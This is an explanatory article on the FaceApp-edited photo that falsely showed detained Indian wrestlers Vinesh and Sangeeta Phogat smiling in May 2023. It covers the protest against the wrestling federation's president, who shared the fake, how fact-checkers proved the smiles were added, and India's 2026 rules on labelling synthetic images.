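# The edited photo of detained wrestlers Vinesh and Sangeeta Phogat smiling, May 2023

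## The wrestlers' protest and the selfie taken on the police bus

On 28 May 2023, police in Delhi detained several of India's best-known wrestlers as they marched in protest against Brij Bhushan Sharan Singh, the president of the Wrestling Federation of India, whom women in the sport had accused of sexual harassment. One of the wrestlers took a selfie on the police bus. That afternoon, an altered copy in which the wrestlers seemed to smile spread on Twitter as supposed proof that their protest was an act. Fact-checkers soon showed that software had added the smiles, but nobody has established who edited the photo.

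### The wrestlers and the federation president

Vinesh Phogat and Sangeeta Phogat come from a wrestling family in Haryana, the northern state that produces many of India's wrestlers. They are cousins, though journalists often call them sisters. Vinesh's father died when she was a child, and she grew up in the home of her uncle Mahavir Singh Phogat, Sangeeta's father, who coached the girls. The 2016 Hindi film *Dangal* made the family famous beyond the sport. By 2023 Vinesh had won medals at the World Championships and gold at the Commonwealth Games. Sangeeta, the youngest of Mahavir's daughters, had won fewer honours.

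Vinesh, Bajrang Punia and Sakshi Malik were the public faces of the protest. Punia, Sangeeta's husband, won a bronze medal at the Tokyo Olympics. Malik won bronze at Rio de Janeiro in 2016, the first Olympic wrestling medal for an Indian woman. Vinesh and Punia joined the Indian National Congress, the main opposition party, in September 2024.

Singh had led the WFI for about a decade, and the federation's influence over who competes gave him power over every wrestler's career. He was also a member of parliament for the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India. The Delhi Police answer to the national government, not the city's, so when they were slow to act on complaints against Singh, the protesters and opposition parties concluded that the government was protecting a party colleague.

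### From the first sit-in to the Supreme Court

The protest began in January 2023 at Jantar Mantar, the usual site for demonstrations in central Delhi. The news agency IANS reports in *Women wrestlers to argue appeal against Brij Bhushan's acquittal in Delhi court* (2026) that the wrestlers accused Singh of sexual harassment and intimidation. They wanted him to resign and the government to dissolve the federation. They went home after the government promised an inquiry. An oversight committee under the boxer Mary Kom gave its findings to the sports ministry on 5 April, but the ministry did not publish them. Babita Phogat, Sangeeta's elder sister and a BJP politician, sat on the committee and complained that its report left out her objections.

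On 23 April the wrestlers returned to Jantar Mantar, now asking for Singh's arrest and publication of the committee's report. Seven women, one of them a minor, had complained to the police, but the police had not registered a first information report, the document that opens a criminal investigation in India. The wrestlers therefore turned to the Supreme Court. Nath describes the proceedings in *From Jantar Mantar to acquittal*, a timeline for the legal news site Bar and Bench. The court agreed on 25 April to hear the plea, and the chief justice called the allegations serious. The government's lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, at first argued that the police needed to make a preliminary inquiry, but on 28 April he told the judges that the police would register a case by the end of the day. The police registered two, one under the law that protects children from sexual offences. The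 judges also told Delhi's police commissioner to assess the threat to the minor, but they declined to appoint a retired judge to oversee the investigation.

Singh denied all the allegations and said he would hang himself if anyone proved a single one. He also questioned the protesters' motives, claiming that 90% of Haryana's players supported him and blaming the "tukde tukde gang", Indian nationalists' insult for left-wing critics they accuse of wanting to break up the country. P. T. Usha, the former sprinter who heads the Indian Olympic Association, accused the wrestlers of indiscipline, though she later visited the site and offered support. Farm unions, the clan councils of north India and most of the large opposition parties backed the wrestlers, which gave Singh's defenders a reason to call the protest political. By late May, people were already arguing over whether the wrestlers were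 sincere, and a picture of them smiling in detention suited those who thought they were not.

### 28 May 2023

By Sunday 28 May, the wrestlers had been living in makeshift tents for nearly 35 days, according to Alam's *Morphed photo shows wrestlers smiling after being detained by police*. Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated India's new parliament building that day, and Singh attended as a member of parliament. The protesters had chosen the same day and place for a women's *mahapanchayat*, a mass assembly modelled on village councils.

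Delhi's police had warned the wrestlers not to march. That morning officers put up heavy barricades, and at the city's borders they detained farm leaders coming to join the assembly. The wrestlers set out anyway. Police blocked them, dragged several of them along the ground and forced them onto buses bound for different police stations. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, cites a report of eight to nine buses full of protesters. Officers then cleared the site at Jantar Mantar, taking down the wrestlers' tents, hoardings and national flag. The police announced that they would allow no more permanent sit-ins there.

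Protesters said they had marched peacefully and that officers had torn women's clothes, while the police said at least 15 of their personnel, most of them women, were injured. The police detained around 700 people across Delhi, including 109 protesters from the protest site, and released the wrestlers that night. They also opened a case against the wrestlers and other organisers for rioting and obstructing public servants. United World Wrestling, the sport's international governing body, condemned the detentions, and the International Olympic Committee called the wrestlers' treatment very disturbing.

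The protest lasted about four more weeks. On 30 May the wrestlers went to the Ganges to throw their medals into the river, but farm leaders talked them out of it. They met the sports minister on 7 June, suspended the protest, and on 25 June announced that they would continue in court rather than on the street. By their account, the government had promised to drop the charges from the march.

### The case against Singh

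On 15 June 2023 the police charged Singh and Vinod Tomar, the WFI's assistant secretary, in a file of roughly 1,500 pages, according to Open Magazine's *Wrestlers’ Case*. The same day they asked for the closure of the separate case involving the minor, whose father had told a magistrate that the complaint was false. A Delhi court closed that case in May 2025. In the adult complainants' case, a court framed charges in May 2024 over the alleged harassment of five women, and Singh pleaded not guilty. After a trial behind closed doors, the magistrate Ashwini Panwar acquitted both men on 3 August 2026. According to IANS, the legal ground was that the prosecution had failed to prove the charges beyond reasonable doubt. *Wrestlers' sexual harassment case against Brij Bhushan Sharan Singh was political*, by Jha, reports that Panwar's order, which the court had not made public, also called the allegations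 "false and fabricated" and saw a political motive behind them. Panwar relied in part on two complainants who had "turned hostile", meaning that they no longer supported the prosecution as witnesses. Four wrestlers appealed on 25 September. They argue, according to Jha's *Sexual harassment*, that the magistrate relied on unimportant slips and on "archaic and stereotypical assumptions" about how victims behave. The appeal court issued notice on 28 September, formally calling on both men to respond. Singh filed his reply on 20 November. The judge then scheduled the wrestlers' arguments for 27 and 28 November and Singh's for 5 and 9 December, all in closed court, according to The New Indian Express' *Brij Bhushan files reply to wrestlers' appeal challenging acquittal* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that Singh came to the court on 5 December for the hearing.

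The court proceedings have no bearing on whether somebody edited the photo. The courts are judging what Singh did or did not do to women wrestlers over a period of years, while the question about the photo is how the wrestlers' faces looked on the bus that afternoon. The answer would be the same whether the appeal court upheld the acquittal or overturned it. The edit is also not evidence for or against the allegations, because someone could fake a picture of an accuser whether or not the accusation is true.

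### The original selfie

The BBC's *Wrestlers' protest* describes the original selfie as showing Vinesh and Sangeeta Phogat sitting in a bus with other detained members of the wrestling team and three police officers. The wrestlers are not smiling in the original. The edited photo adds smiles and is otherwise identical.

The BBC asked both women about the selfie taken on the police bus. Sangeeta replied by message that they had been "uncertain and scared" about where the police were taking them, and had wanted to know who else was in custody. By her account, the picture was a way to record who was there. She had a stake in the matter and gave this explanation after the edited photo had spread, but it fits the circumstances. The police were dividing the protesters among several buses and stations, so a wrestler on one bus had no easy way of knowing who was on the others, and friends outside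 could have seen from a picture with many faces who was on this one.

It is less clear who took the selfie. The BBC attributes it to one of the wrestlers without saying which. Its reporters questioned Vinesh and Sangeeta together, and Sangeeta answered as "we", explaining why the group wanted a picture but not who took it.

It is also unclear how the picture got from the phone to the public. Alt News found the original selfie in a tweet that the journalist Mandeep Punia posted at 12:28 pm, with a line in Hindi saying that the Delhi Police had detained Vinesh too. (Punia is a common surname in Haryana, and this is not Bajrang Punia.) Logically Facts and The Quint also traced the picture to him. The BBC gives the time of the first post as 12:31 and does not name the user. These may be two different tweets, or one of the times may be slightly off. The earliest post that anyone has found may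 also not be the first. If Mandeep Punia was not on the bus himself, somebody must have sent him the picture, and it could have passed through several private chats before it reached Twitter. It is therefore unclear how many people had a copy by 12:30. Both times are well before the earliest smiling version that the BBC could find, so this uncertainty matters little to the question of editing.

### "Morphed", "IT cell" and "toolkit"

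Three expressions that run through the Indian coverage need a gloss for readers elsewhere.

"Morphed" is the usual word in Indian English for a digitally altered picture. In computer graphics, morphing an image means gradually turning it into another, but the Indian usage covers any doctoring, from a pasted-in head to an added smile. *Photo Of Wrestler Vinesh Phogat Smiling In Police Van Is Morphed*, a fact-check for the site BOOM (Chowdhury, 2023), uses "morphed" in its headline and "digitally manipulated" just below it to mean the same thing. A wrestler or politician who called the photo morphed was therefore not making a claim about artificial intelligence.

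"IT cell" is short for the BJP's Information Technology cell, which runs the party's social media work, but critics of the party also use the phrase for its online supporters, including those with no link to the unit. The two senses are easy to confuse. National Herald's *FACT CHECK*, from a newspaper with close ties to Congress, blames "BJP supporters" in its headline for the fakes, then says in its opening sentence that the supporters "and their IT cell" circulated them. Proving an accusation against the unit would take evidence from inside the organisation, while the looser accusation means only that people who favour the BJP shared the picture. Congress accused the unit itself of tampering with the original selfie, and the BBC reported that there was no evidence for this.

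Alt News preserved one caption on the edited photo that read "Toolkit Activated. Mission Accomplished." Among activists, a toolkit is an ordinary planning document that suggests hashtags, dates and people to write to. The word took on a darker meaning in India in February 2021, during the long farmers' protest against new agricultural laws. The Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg tweeted a link to a toolkit, and the Delhi Police arrested a young Indian activist, Disha Ravi, for helping to edit it. Since then, government supporters have used "toolkit" to mean a coordinated plot behind a protest, often with a hint of foreign direction. To readers who knew this usage, the caption meant that the wrestlers were carrying out a plan and were smiling because their arrest had gone as intended.

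## Who shared the edited photo, and how wrestlers and politicians responded

Fact-checkers saved many of the posts that spread the edited photo, some before users deleted them, so it is fairly clear who shared it and when. The posts are much weaker evidence about who made it, though wrestlers and Congress politicians named a culprit within about a day.

### From the first post to the fact-checks

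The two reported times for the first post of the original selfie, 12:28 pm and 12:31 pm, almost certainly refer to the same tweet. Twitter encodes the posting time in each tweet's ID. Alt News' *Wrestlers detained in Delhi* (2023) links to Mandeep Punia's tweet, whose ID corresponds to 12:31 pm Indian time, the time the BBC reported.

The first edited copy that the BBC found went up at around 2 pm, about 90 minutes after the selfie became public. The BBC does not name the user, who added a text in Hindi telling the wrestlers to be ashamed of stirring up unrest just because they did not want to compete in the national games. An earlier copy may have existed in a private chat or a deleted tweet. Whoever made the edit had at most about 90 minutes to do it, unless they received the selfie privately before it was public.

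Other outlets describe a longer gap. According to The Quint's *Photo of Wrestlers Vinesh and Sangeeta Phogat Smiling During Detention Is Fake*, the original appeared "hours" before the smiling photo went viral. Alam uses nearly the same words, and Borgohain (2023), in *Viral photo of wrestlers Vinesh and Sangeeta Phogat smiling is manipulated*, also writes of hours. This is compatible with the BBC's 90 minutes, because a picture can be online for a while before it spreads widely. The journalist Abhijit Majumder, whose post several fact-checkers used as an example, tweeted the photo at 4:28 pm, almost four hours after the original appeared. Scroll, citing The Quint, wrote instead that the original came hours before the edited picture "emerged", which is wrong if the BBC dated its copy correctly.

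The Phogats' own part in sharing the picture is also unclear. The Bridge's *Neeraj Chopra condemns 'manhandling' of protesting wrestlers, morphed images surface* (2023) reports that both women uploaded the selfie, while the news site Editorji says Vinesh did. Neither gives a link or a time, so one of the women may well have posted the picture without being the first.

Twitter users were calling the smiling version a fake by early evening, if not before. At 6:45 pm, a user named Rahul Tahiliani posted the two versions together and labelled one fake. The Bridge, a sports site, mentioned the edit in a story last updated at 7:09 pm. At 7:13 pm, Uzair Rizvi, a journalist with the news agency AFP, posted a clip of FaceApp, a phone app that can add a smile to a face. Bajrang Punia's warning came at 7:26 pm, about five and a half hours after the first edited copy. NDTV, a national broadcaster, reported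 his denial the same day.

The full fact-checks did not appear until Monday 29 May, when Alt News published at 5:21 pm and Chowdhury at 5:53 pm, both more than 27 hours after the edited photo first appeared. Borgohain's fact-check came out the same day.

### The accounts that shared it

The table lists the sharers Alt News identified. The times come from their tweets' ID numbers, which are not available for the two posts the users deleted.

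| Sharer | Role | Posted | What the post alleged | Deleted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abhijit Majumder | Journalist, former editor of the newspaper Mail Today | 28 May, 4:28 pm | "Mission Toolkit accomplished" | Still online on 29 May |
| @randomsena | Verified account | 28 May, 5:47 pm | "Propaganda Vs Reality" | Still online on 29 May |
| @wokeflix_ | Verified meme account | 28 May, 5:55 pm | The protest was a "toolkit" that had done its job | Still online on 29 May |
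| @RealAtulsay | Verified account | 28 May, 6:25 pm | "Selfie of the day", with a note that the protest was fake | Still online on 29 May |
| Ashoke Pandit | Filmmaker | Time unknown | The smiles were the wrestlers' real face after "drama" on the road | Yes |
| Kreately | Pro-BJP website | Time unknown | The smiles contradicted the scenes on the street | Yes |
| Amitava Chakravorty | General secretary of the BJP in West Bengal | 29 May, 7:48 am | "Drama is over. Now all going home smiling." | Still online on 29 May |

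Twitter had by then begun selling its blue tick to anyone, so "verified" status does not show who ran the three accounts without a named owner.

The people who shared the photo made two accusations in their captions. Chakravorty and @RealAtulsay treated the protest as an act, and Chakravorty added that the wrestlers had only come for a photo that would spoil the day's inaugurations. Majumder and @wokeflix_ went further and called it a "toolkit", meaning a planned operation. Pandit made both accusations in a caption that Chowdhury translates in full, writing that the wrestlers had put on a drama and had joined a toolkit that "works to break our country". An unnamed user whom Borgohain quotes took the smiles to mean that the wrestlers were happy about their arrest, and declared the toolkit's agenda accomplished.

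Four of the seven posted the edited photo alongside, or in reply to, genuine pictures of the police using force. Pandit posted it in reply to Raj Babbar, an actor and Congress politician who had shared images of the scuffle. Kreately placed it beside a picture of officers pinning the wrestlers to the ground, @randomsena did much the same, and Chakravorty added it to a set of protest photos. The genuine pictures were embarrassing for the government, and showing the wrestlers smiling on the bus shortly afterwards made the scuffle look staged.

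Several posts used similar wording, which copying explains at least as well as somebody handing out captions. Majumder's line about a toolkit had been public for almost an hour and a half when @wokeflix_ posted a longer version of it, and Chowdhury found Twitter and Facebook users who had reproduced Pandit's photo and caption exactly.

It is hard to tell which of the people who shared the picture knew it was false. The original selfie had been on Twitter for hours before any of the dated posts in the table, but someone who saw only the smiling version would have had no particular reason to look for another. Chakravorty has the weakest excuse, having posted more than twelve hours after Bajrang Punia's warning, which national media had already reported, but may still not have seen it. Pandit and Kreately may have deleted their posts because they accepted the correction or because Punia had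 threatened to file complaints. Neither fact-check mentions an explanation or an apology. The BBC reported that some BJP leaders and supporters shared the photo and that a few later deleted it, but did not name them.

Few figures are available for the photo's reach. The Quint reported more than "5,00,00" views for a tweet by Harsh Vardhan Tripathi, who describes himself as a journalist, and more than 37,000 for another user's tweet. The comma in the first figure is misplaced, so it could mean 50,000 or 500,000, which is written 5,00,000 in the Indian style. Twitter counts a view each time a tweet appears on a screen, so the figures include repeat views and people who opened the tweet to argue with it. There is no total for all the copies on Twitter, Facebook and private messaging apps, and the counts on the deleted tweets are lost.

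### What the wrestlers said and did

Bajrang Punia posted the two versions side by side on Twitter and, as Chowdhury notes, on Facebook. In the tweet, which The News Minute (2023) reproduces in Hindi, he wrote that "IT cell" people were spreading a false picture and that the wrestlers would file a complaint against anyone who posted it. Scroll and NDTV translate the last part as "whoever posted", but the Hindi verb is in the future tense. Read literally, Punia was warning people not to post the picture from then on, not announcing action against those who already had. He accused the "IT cell" of spreading the photo but did not say who had edited it.

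The police released the wrestlers late that night, so Punia, or someone running the account, apparently sent the warning while Punia was still in custody. Vinesh and other protesters retweeted it. Sangeeta retweeted Tahiliani's comparison, which also called the smiling version a fake that the "IT cell" was sharing.

Sakshi Malik told the news agency ANI on Monday that the people responsible had "no shame at all" and wondered how God could create them. She said that "pasting smiles on the faces of girls who are disturbed" showed they had no heart. In Editorji's version, she ends by saying that the IT cell was trying to defame the wrestlers. National Herald has "they" instead of "the IT cell", so it is unclear how directly she accused the BJP's IT cell. National Herald also places Malik in the selfie, behind the Phogats, which would make her an eyewitness to their expressions, but neither the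 BBC nor the fact-checkers identify her on that bus.

No public record indicates that the wrestlers later filed a complaint about the photo, or that the police investigated anyone for making or sharing it. The wrestlers may have had more pressing concerns, including the police case against them over the march. A complaint could also have led to nothing and gone unreported. A police investigation was probably the best chance of finding whoever edited the photo, since the police, unlike journalists, can ask companies for account records.

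### The accusation against the BJP's IT cell

Congress took up the charge on Monday, when Alka Lamba, one of its leaders, told a press conference at the party's headquarters that the BJP's IT department had used an app to tamper with photos of the wrestlers and had tarnished their image. Udayavani's *BJP standing with WFI chief emboldening criminals to commit atrocities against women* (2023), a report from the news agency PTI, quotes Lamba accusing the BJP of "character assassination" and of trying to "sell lies". Lamba also linked the BJP's support for Singh to the murder of a 16-year-old girl in Delhi, and claimed that critical replies to a minister's tweet about the new parliament had been "hidden". The PTI report mentions no evidence for the tampering charge, and the BBC wrote that there had been none.

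Other opposition leaders made statements about what the police had done, without addressing the selfie. Scroll quotes Rahul Gandhi of Congress, who accused Modi of crushing the people's voice on the streets, and Akhilesh Yadav of the Samajwadi Party, who said the BJP was insulting the country's daughters. Hemant Soren, then chief minister of Jharkhand, demanded the wrestlers' release, according to The Bridge.

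The BJP does not seem to have answered Lamba in public. Neither PTI nor the BBC reports a reply. NDTV reported that Dependra Pathak, a senior Delhi police officer, defended the detentions and called the wrestlers' behaviour "highly irresponsible", but he was talking about the march. The party's silence is not an admission, because parties leave many accusations unanswered and a denial would have drawn more attention to a fake that several BJP supporters had shared.

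The posts show that at least one BJP office-holder, Chakravorty, shared the edited photo, as did other people who favoured the party. This supports Punia's accusation if "IT cell" is used loosely, but not Lamba's accusation against the unit itself. The original selfie was on a public Twitter feed and FaceApp was free to download, so anyone who disliked the protest could have added the smiles in a few minutes, without special skill or instructions. The earliest known copy came from a user whom the BBC did not name and who may have found it elsewhere. A member of the unit could also have made the edit, so Lamba's accusation is possible but unproven.

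National Herald, which has ties to Congress, reported the charge as fact. It also said Rizvi had demonstrated how "the IT cell had morphed the photograph". But in the tweet, which The News Minute reproduces, Rizvi wrote that FaceApp had produced the smiles and did not say who had used it.

There is no sign that Congress wrote the wrestlers' accusation for them, although Punia and Vinesh later joined the party. They joined more than fifteen months after the photo, and Punia's tweet came a day before Lamba's press conference. In DW's *India* (2024), one of them explains the decision by recalling which parties had stood by the wrestlers when the police dragged them along the road. The detentions may therefore have helped to push them towards Congress.

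### Misleading pictures that favoured the wrestlers

Some of the wrestlers' sympathisers also spread a false picture that week. It showed a person lying on the ground with a policeman's boot on their face, and people shared it as a photo of Malik. Mukesh Ahlawat, a legislator from the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), which then governed Delhi, posted it on 28 May and asked whether it showed Malik. He wrote that, if the picture was from that day, it was hard to tell whether the country was India or the Taliban's. Kirti Pathak, an AAP official in Rajasthan, posted it the next day with the same question. The journalist and author Ziya Us Salam presented it as a picture of a medal-winning woman wrestler and denounced a "fascist regime", but later deleted the tweet.

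The person under the boot was Ranjit Singh, a 22-year-old farmer from Punjab. Alt News' *Photo from 2021 farmers' stir falsely viral as Sakshi Malik pinned to the ground* (2023) traced the picture to a PTI photographer, who took it on 29 January 2021 during clashes at the Singhu border, one of the main sites of the farmers' protest outside Delhi. The photo was unaltered, and only its caption was false. The caption exaggerated real events, since police did drag and pin down wrestlers on 28 May. The edited photo, by contrast, reversed the mood of the original scene. Both pictures misled people about the same day, and politicians shared both without checking them.

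Congress also posted an altered image of a wrestler on 1 June, three days after Lamba had accused the BJP of tampering with photos. It was a composite of Modi looking at a portrait of Vinesh in tears, captioned "Beti rulao" (roughly "make the daughter cry"), a play on the government's slogan "Beti Bachao, Beti Padhao" ("save the daughter, educate the daughter"). The Free Press Journal called this image "morphed" too, but understood it as a dig at Modi's silence. Unlike the edited selfie, which worked only on people who thought it was real, the composite would have fooled few viewers.

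## How fact-checkers showed that the smiles were added

The fact-checkers worked from copies of the selfie on Twitter and Facebook. They searched for an earlier version, tried to recreate the edited photo from it, and compared the faces with other pictures of the two women. Of these methods, recreating the photo gave by far the best evidence. None of the fact-checkers reported examining the file on the phone that took the selfie, which would have been the most direct evidence of how the wrestlers looked.

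### The earlier upload

Borgohain, Alam and The Quint all began with a reverse image search, which looks for pictures that resemble a given one and can find versions in which only the faces differ. The search led all three to Mandeep Punia's tweet. Factly's *This photo of the detained wrestlers smiling in a police van* also points to his upload, and mentions comments from users who already suspected FaceApp. Chowdhury instead read the replies to Ashoke Pandit's tweet, where people had posted the same picture without the smiles.

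Twitter, not the user, sets a tweet's timestamp, so the unsmiling version was certainly public before the earliest known smiling one. The wrestlers' supporters therefore could not have made the unsmiling version in response to the mockery.

The earlier tweet does not show which version came out of the camera, because people can upload pictures in a different order from the one in which they made them. A supporter could in principle have taken a cheerful selfie, removed the smiles with an app and posted the result, and somebody else could have released the genuine picture later. So after finding the earlier tweet, The Quint also asked which of the two pictures was real.

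Fact-checkers had an easier job in a similar case the year before. After Japan's former prime minister Shinzo Abe was assassinated in July 2022, users of the Chinese platform Weibo shared pictures of two Japanese newsreaders apparently grinning as they announced his death. Annie Lab's *False* (2022) traced the pictures to FaceApp, whose watermark was still faintly visible in a corner under the marks of several Weibo users. Recordings of both broadcasts showed that neither newsreader had smiled. The selfie on the police bus had no broadcast to compare it with, and none of the fact-checks mentions a FaceApp watermark, so the fact-checkers had to find out whether the app could produce the edited photo.

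### The reproduction test

In a reproduction test, a fact-checker runs the original selfie through an editing app and compares the result with the edited photo. Uzair Rizvi's clip was an early demonstration. Editorji writes that Rizvi used "the same viral photos", presumably meaning the version without smiles, since adding a smile to a face that already has one would show little. Seven outlets then did the test themselves.

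| Outlet or author | Picture put through FaceApp | Description of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Alt News | Mandeep Punia's upload | "the exact viral image" |
| Chowdhury, for BOOM | Bajrang Punia's copy | "an exact match" |
| BBC | The original version | "exactly the same smiling image" |
| Borgohain, for Logically Facts | The original picture | "identical results" |
| Alam, for NewsMeter | Not specified | "the same result" |
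| The Quint | Not specified | "a similar result" |
| Factly | Not clearly specified | "similar results" |

The choice of starting picture matters because Bajrang Punia posted his copy after the edited photo had spread, so a sceptic could suspect him of preparing it. Alt News avoided this by starting from Mandeep Punia's upload, which was public before the earliest known edited copy. Both starting pictures led to the same smiles, which suggests that small differences in image quality between copies did not affect the outcome much.

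### How a smile filter works

FaceApp's developer has not published the filter's design, but software of this kind generally works as follows:

1. **Find the face.** The software locates each face and marks points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It uses these points to rotate and scale the face into a standard position, then cuts out that part of the picture.
2. **Change the expression.** A neural network redraws the face. It has learned from a large collection of photos how smiling and unsmiling faces tend to differ. In one common design, the network turns the face into a list of numbers, *z*, and adds a second list, *d*, that corresponds to "more smile". It then draws a new face from *z* + *αd*, where *α* sets how strong the smile should be.
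3. **Blend it back.** The software returns the new face to its original place, softens the edges and matches the colours. The rest of the photo stays as it was.

The second step changes more than the mouth, because a convincing smile also raises the cheeks, deepens the folds beside the nose and narrows the eyes. The network must also generate whatever the original photo does not show. If the person's lips were closed, for example, it draws teeth that would look plausible on an average face.

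### Why a match shows which picture came first

The test is informative because the app has to invent details such as teeth and creases. Two apps whose networks learned from different photos would draw different teeth and put the creases in different places, so a close match points to one app. Chowdhury tried several AI-based apps and reported a match only for FaceApp, but did not name the others or show their results. Factly observed that many apps can add a smile, and tried FaceApp's filter on a photo of the actor Amitabh Bachchan. This confirmed that the filter works on other people, but running the selfie through a rival app would have been a better control.

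A match also shows that the smiles were added rather than removed. If FaceApp created them, running the same filter again on the original selfie should reproduce them. If somebody had instead removed real smiles, the edit would have painted over the women's teeth and the real shape of their cheeks. Applied to that edited picture, FaceApp would have drawn its own standard smiles, which would be very unlikely to match the real smiles of several people at once.

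This argument depends on the filter producing the same output from the same input and settings. The fact-checkers' results suggest that it did, since several of them separately obtained the same smiles. None of them reports trying to recover the original selfie by removing the smiles from the edited photo. Failure to recover it would have added a little support, but the match between the filtered selfie and the edited photo is already hard to explain in any other way.

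All seven outlets judged the match by eye, and none published a numerical comparison. Chowdhury published a screen recording of the edit and placed FaceApp's output beside the viral image, while Alt News and Alam published videos, so readers could judge for themselves. "Exact" in these reports can only mean that the fact-checkers saw no difference. Twitter and Facebook compress pictures when users upload them, which slightly changes many of the pixels, so even two copies of the same photo will rarely be identical.

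A simple numerical check would have been to line up the two pictures and average the squared differences in brightness between matching pixels. A low average means a close match. The calculation would need to cover only the mouths and cheeks, because the bus and the police officers look the same in both versions and would make almost any edit score well. Repeating it with other apps would have shown whether FaceApp's output was clearly closer. These figures would also have shown whether the match that The Quint and Factly called "similar" was any less close than the one described elsewhere as "exact". But the match was easy to judge by eye. The testers had several faces to compare, each with its own teeth and creases, and people working separately reached the same conclusion.

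### Teeth and dimples

Many people on Twitter were suspicious without using FaceApp. The YouTuber Dhruv Rathee, whom Editorji quotes, pointed to the "perfect-looking teeth" that AI gives people. Another user noticed that Vinesh had prominent dimples in the smiling picture but none in older photos on her Instagram account. Alt News, The Quint, Alam and Borgohain made similar comparisons for both women and found no dimples in their other pictures. Borgohain added that their teeth were almost perfectly aligned in the edited photo and less so in photos the women had posted themselves. The BBC also found that their teeth looked different.

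The dimples, smoother skin and whiter teeth are the weakest clues in the case. A dimple can show in one smile and not in another, depending on how broad the smile is and where the light falls. Phone cameras often smooth skin and brighten faces automatically, and strong light can make anyone's teeth look whiter. The fact-checkers also chose which older photos to use, and none says how many they looked at. A mismatch is a reason to examine a picture more closely, but an unexpected dimple would not have been enough to call it fake. A lack of unexpected dimples would be even weaker evidence that a picture is real, because a better filter could produce a smile without them.

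Benjamin Strick, an investigator at the Centre for Information Resilience, a British non-profit, told the BBC that besides the dimples he noticed "a similar smile on all faces", with bright white teeth on each. This is a stronger clue, and it does not depend on old photos. People photographed at the same moment would normally smile in slightly different ways, if they all smiled at all, whereas a single filter tends to give everyone much the same mouth.

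The BBC's other experts were cautious about relying on such signs. Sophie Nightingale, who studies artificial intelligence at Lancaster University, said that in sophisticated edits, clues were unlikely to be enough "to be 100% sure". The Indian fact-checker Pankaj Jain said that until then anyone could catch a fake, but that catching one would become very difficult. Jain probably overstated how easy it had been. Strick thought people could easily believe the edited photo was real if they didn't look closely, and those who shared it included a former newspaper editor and a state-level BJP official.

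### The video of Vinesh waving

Some users answered the accusation of fakery with a genuine video of Vinesh smiling and waving from a police vehicle as officers took her away. An account named @MrSinha_ posted it on 28 May and asked sarcastically whether this was edited too. They argued that if Vinesh really had smiled in custody, it hardly mattered whether an app had added a smile to the selfie.

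According to Alt News, Vinesh was being sarcastic as well. The words in the video are "Naya desh mubarak ho", which Alt News translates as "Congratulations on a new India" and The Quint, more literally, as congratulations on a new country. This was a bitter joke on the day of the new parliament's inauguration, so a smile that accompanied it is poor evidence that Vinesh was enjoying the arrest or had staged the protest.

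The video and the selfie show different moments, so even a sincere smile in the video would not make the selfie genuine. The video does count against any claim that Vinesh never smiled after being detained. The Quint came close to making that claim when it wrote that footage of the police detaining the wrestlers had "proved" the story of a smiling wrestler false. That footage shows a struggle in the street, so it cannot show what somebody's face looked like on a bus later.

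The video showed Vinesh really smiling on the same day, and Alt News noted that she has no dimple in it. This gave fact-checkers a better comparison than an Instagram portrait, which was taken at another time and may have been retouched. The video also came from people trying to discredit her, so nobody could accuse the wrestlers' supporters of picking a convenient picture.

### The same check in 2026

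A fact-checker who saw a similar picture today could still start with a reverse image search. An earlier copy would be as useful as it was in 2023, with the same limits.

The reproduction test would be less reliable with current image editors. Many of them follow a written instruction, such as "make them smile", and build the new picture from random noise. Unless the user can fix the random starting point, two runs on the same photo will produce slightly different teeth and creases. Many more tools can also now add a convincing smile. A close match would still be strong evidence of editing, but failing to find one would be almost no evidence that the photo was real.

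Automatic detectors offer another way to find edits, and the Indian government has introduced detection tools called Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), an IANS report. Small edits to a face are difficult for such software to detect. A detector trained to recognise entirely artificial pictures will find that most of an edited selfie is authentic, because the altered pixels are confined to a few patches around the mouths and cheeks. Compression and resizing on social media can erase the faint statistical traces there. A phone's automatic skin smoothing may also leave traces, which could lead a detector to flag a genuine photo. The original selfie showed fact-checkers what the faces had looked like before the edit, which even a correct alarm would not do.

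Watermarks avoid some of this guesswork if the editing tool adds one. SynthID, which Google introduced in August 2023, makes tiny changes to an image's pixels that people cannot see but matching software can detect. FaceApp could not have used it in May of that year, so a SynthID check on the edited photo would have found nothing. The absence of the mark therefore does not show that a picture is genuine. Google also warned, when it extended SynthID to an editing function in its Photos app in 2025, that some edits might be too small for the watermark to register.

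### India's rules on synthetic pictures

India now requires platforms to label many altered pictures. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued the new rules on 10 February 2026 under the number G.S.R. 120(E), according to its *Corrigenda* (2026), a notice correcting some legal references. The rules took effect on 20 February, according to the legal news service SCC Online (2026) and Hairsine's *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (2026).

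The rules amend India's existing code for internet companies and apply to "synthetically generated information". This covers sound and images that somebody has "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource". The result must also look authentic and show a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to think is real. The smiles in the edited photo fit each part of this definition, which includes altered photos as well as wholly artificial ones.

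Routine or good-faith editing is exempt from synthetic labelling if it does not materially change the meaning of the original. ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* (2026), a PTI report on the ministry's guidance, gives examples such as correcting colour balance and steadying a shaky video, but none that concerns a facial expression. It would still be hard to argue that the wrestlers' smiles were a routine correction, because the captions used them to present a picture of an arrest as proof of a hoax.

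It is less obvious whether a platform would have to label such a picture or block it. Nishith Desai Associates, an Indian law firm, explains that the rules prohibit synthetic content that deceptively misrepresents an event or a person's identity, voice, conduct or statements. Smiling on a police bus is conduct in the ordinary sense, so the edited photo is probably prohibited. A family portrait brightened with the same filter would probably need a label at most. To tell these cases apart, a platform would need to know who was in the picture and what people were using it to say, since detecting altered pixels would not be enough. The law firm notes that companies must develop their own ways of deciding whether a change is "material".

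The tool or platform must add a prominent label to permitted synthetic content and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata that identifies the system used. *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026), by the international law firm Freshfields, notes that the ministry dropped a draft requirement for the label to fill at least 10% of the picture. In April the ministry proposed that labels stay visible for as long as the content runs, according to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026). This would affect videos but make little difference to a still photo. Platforms must not let users remove labels or metadata, but a user can take a screenshot, which doesn't keep the original metadata, and then crop out the label.

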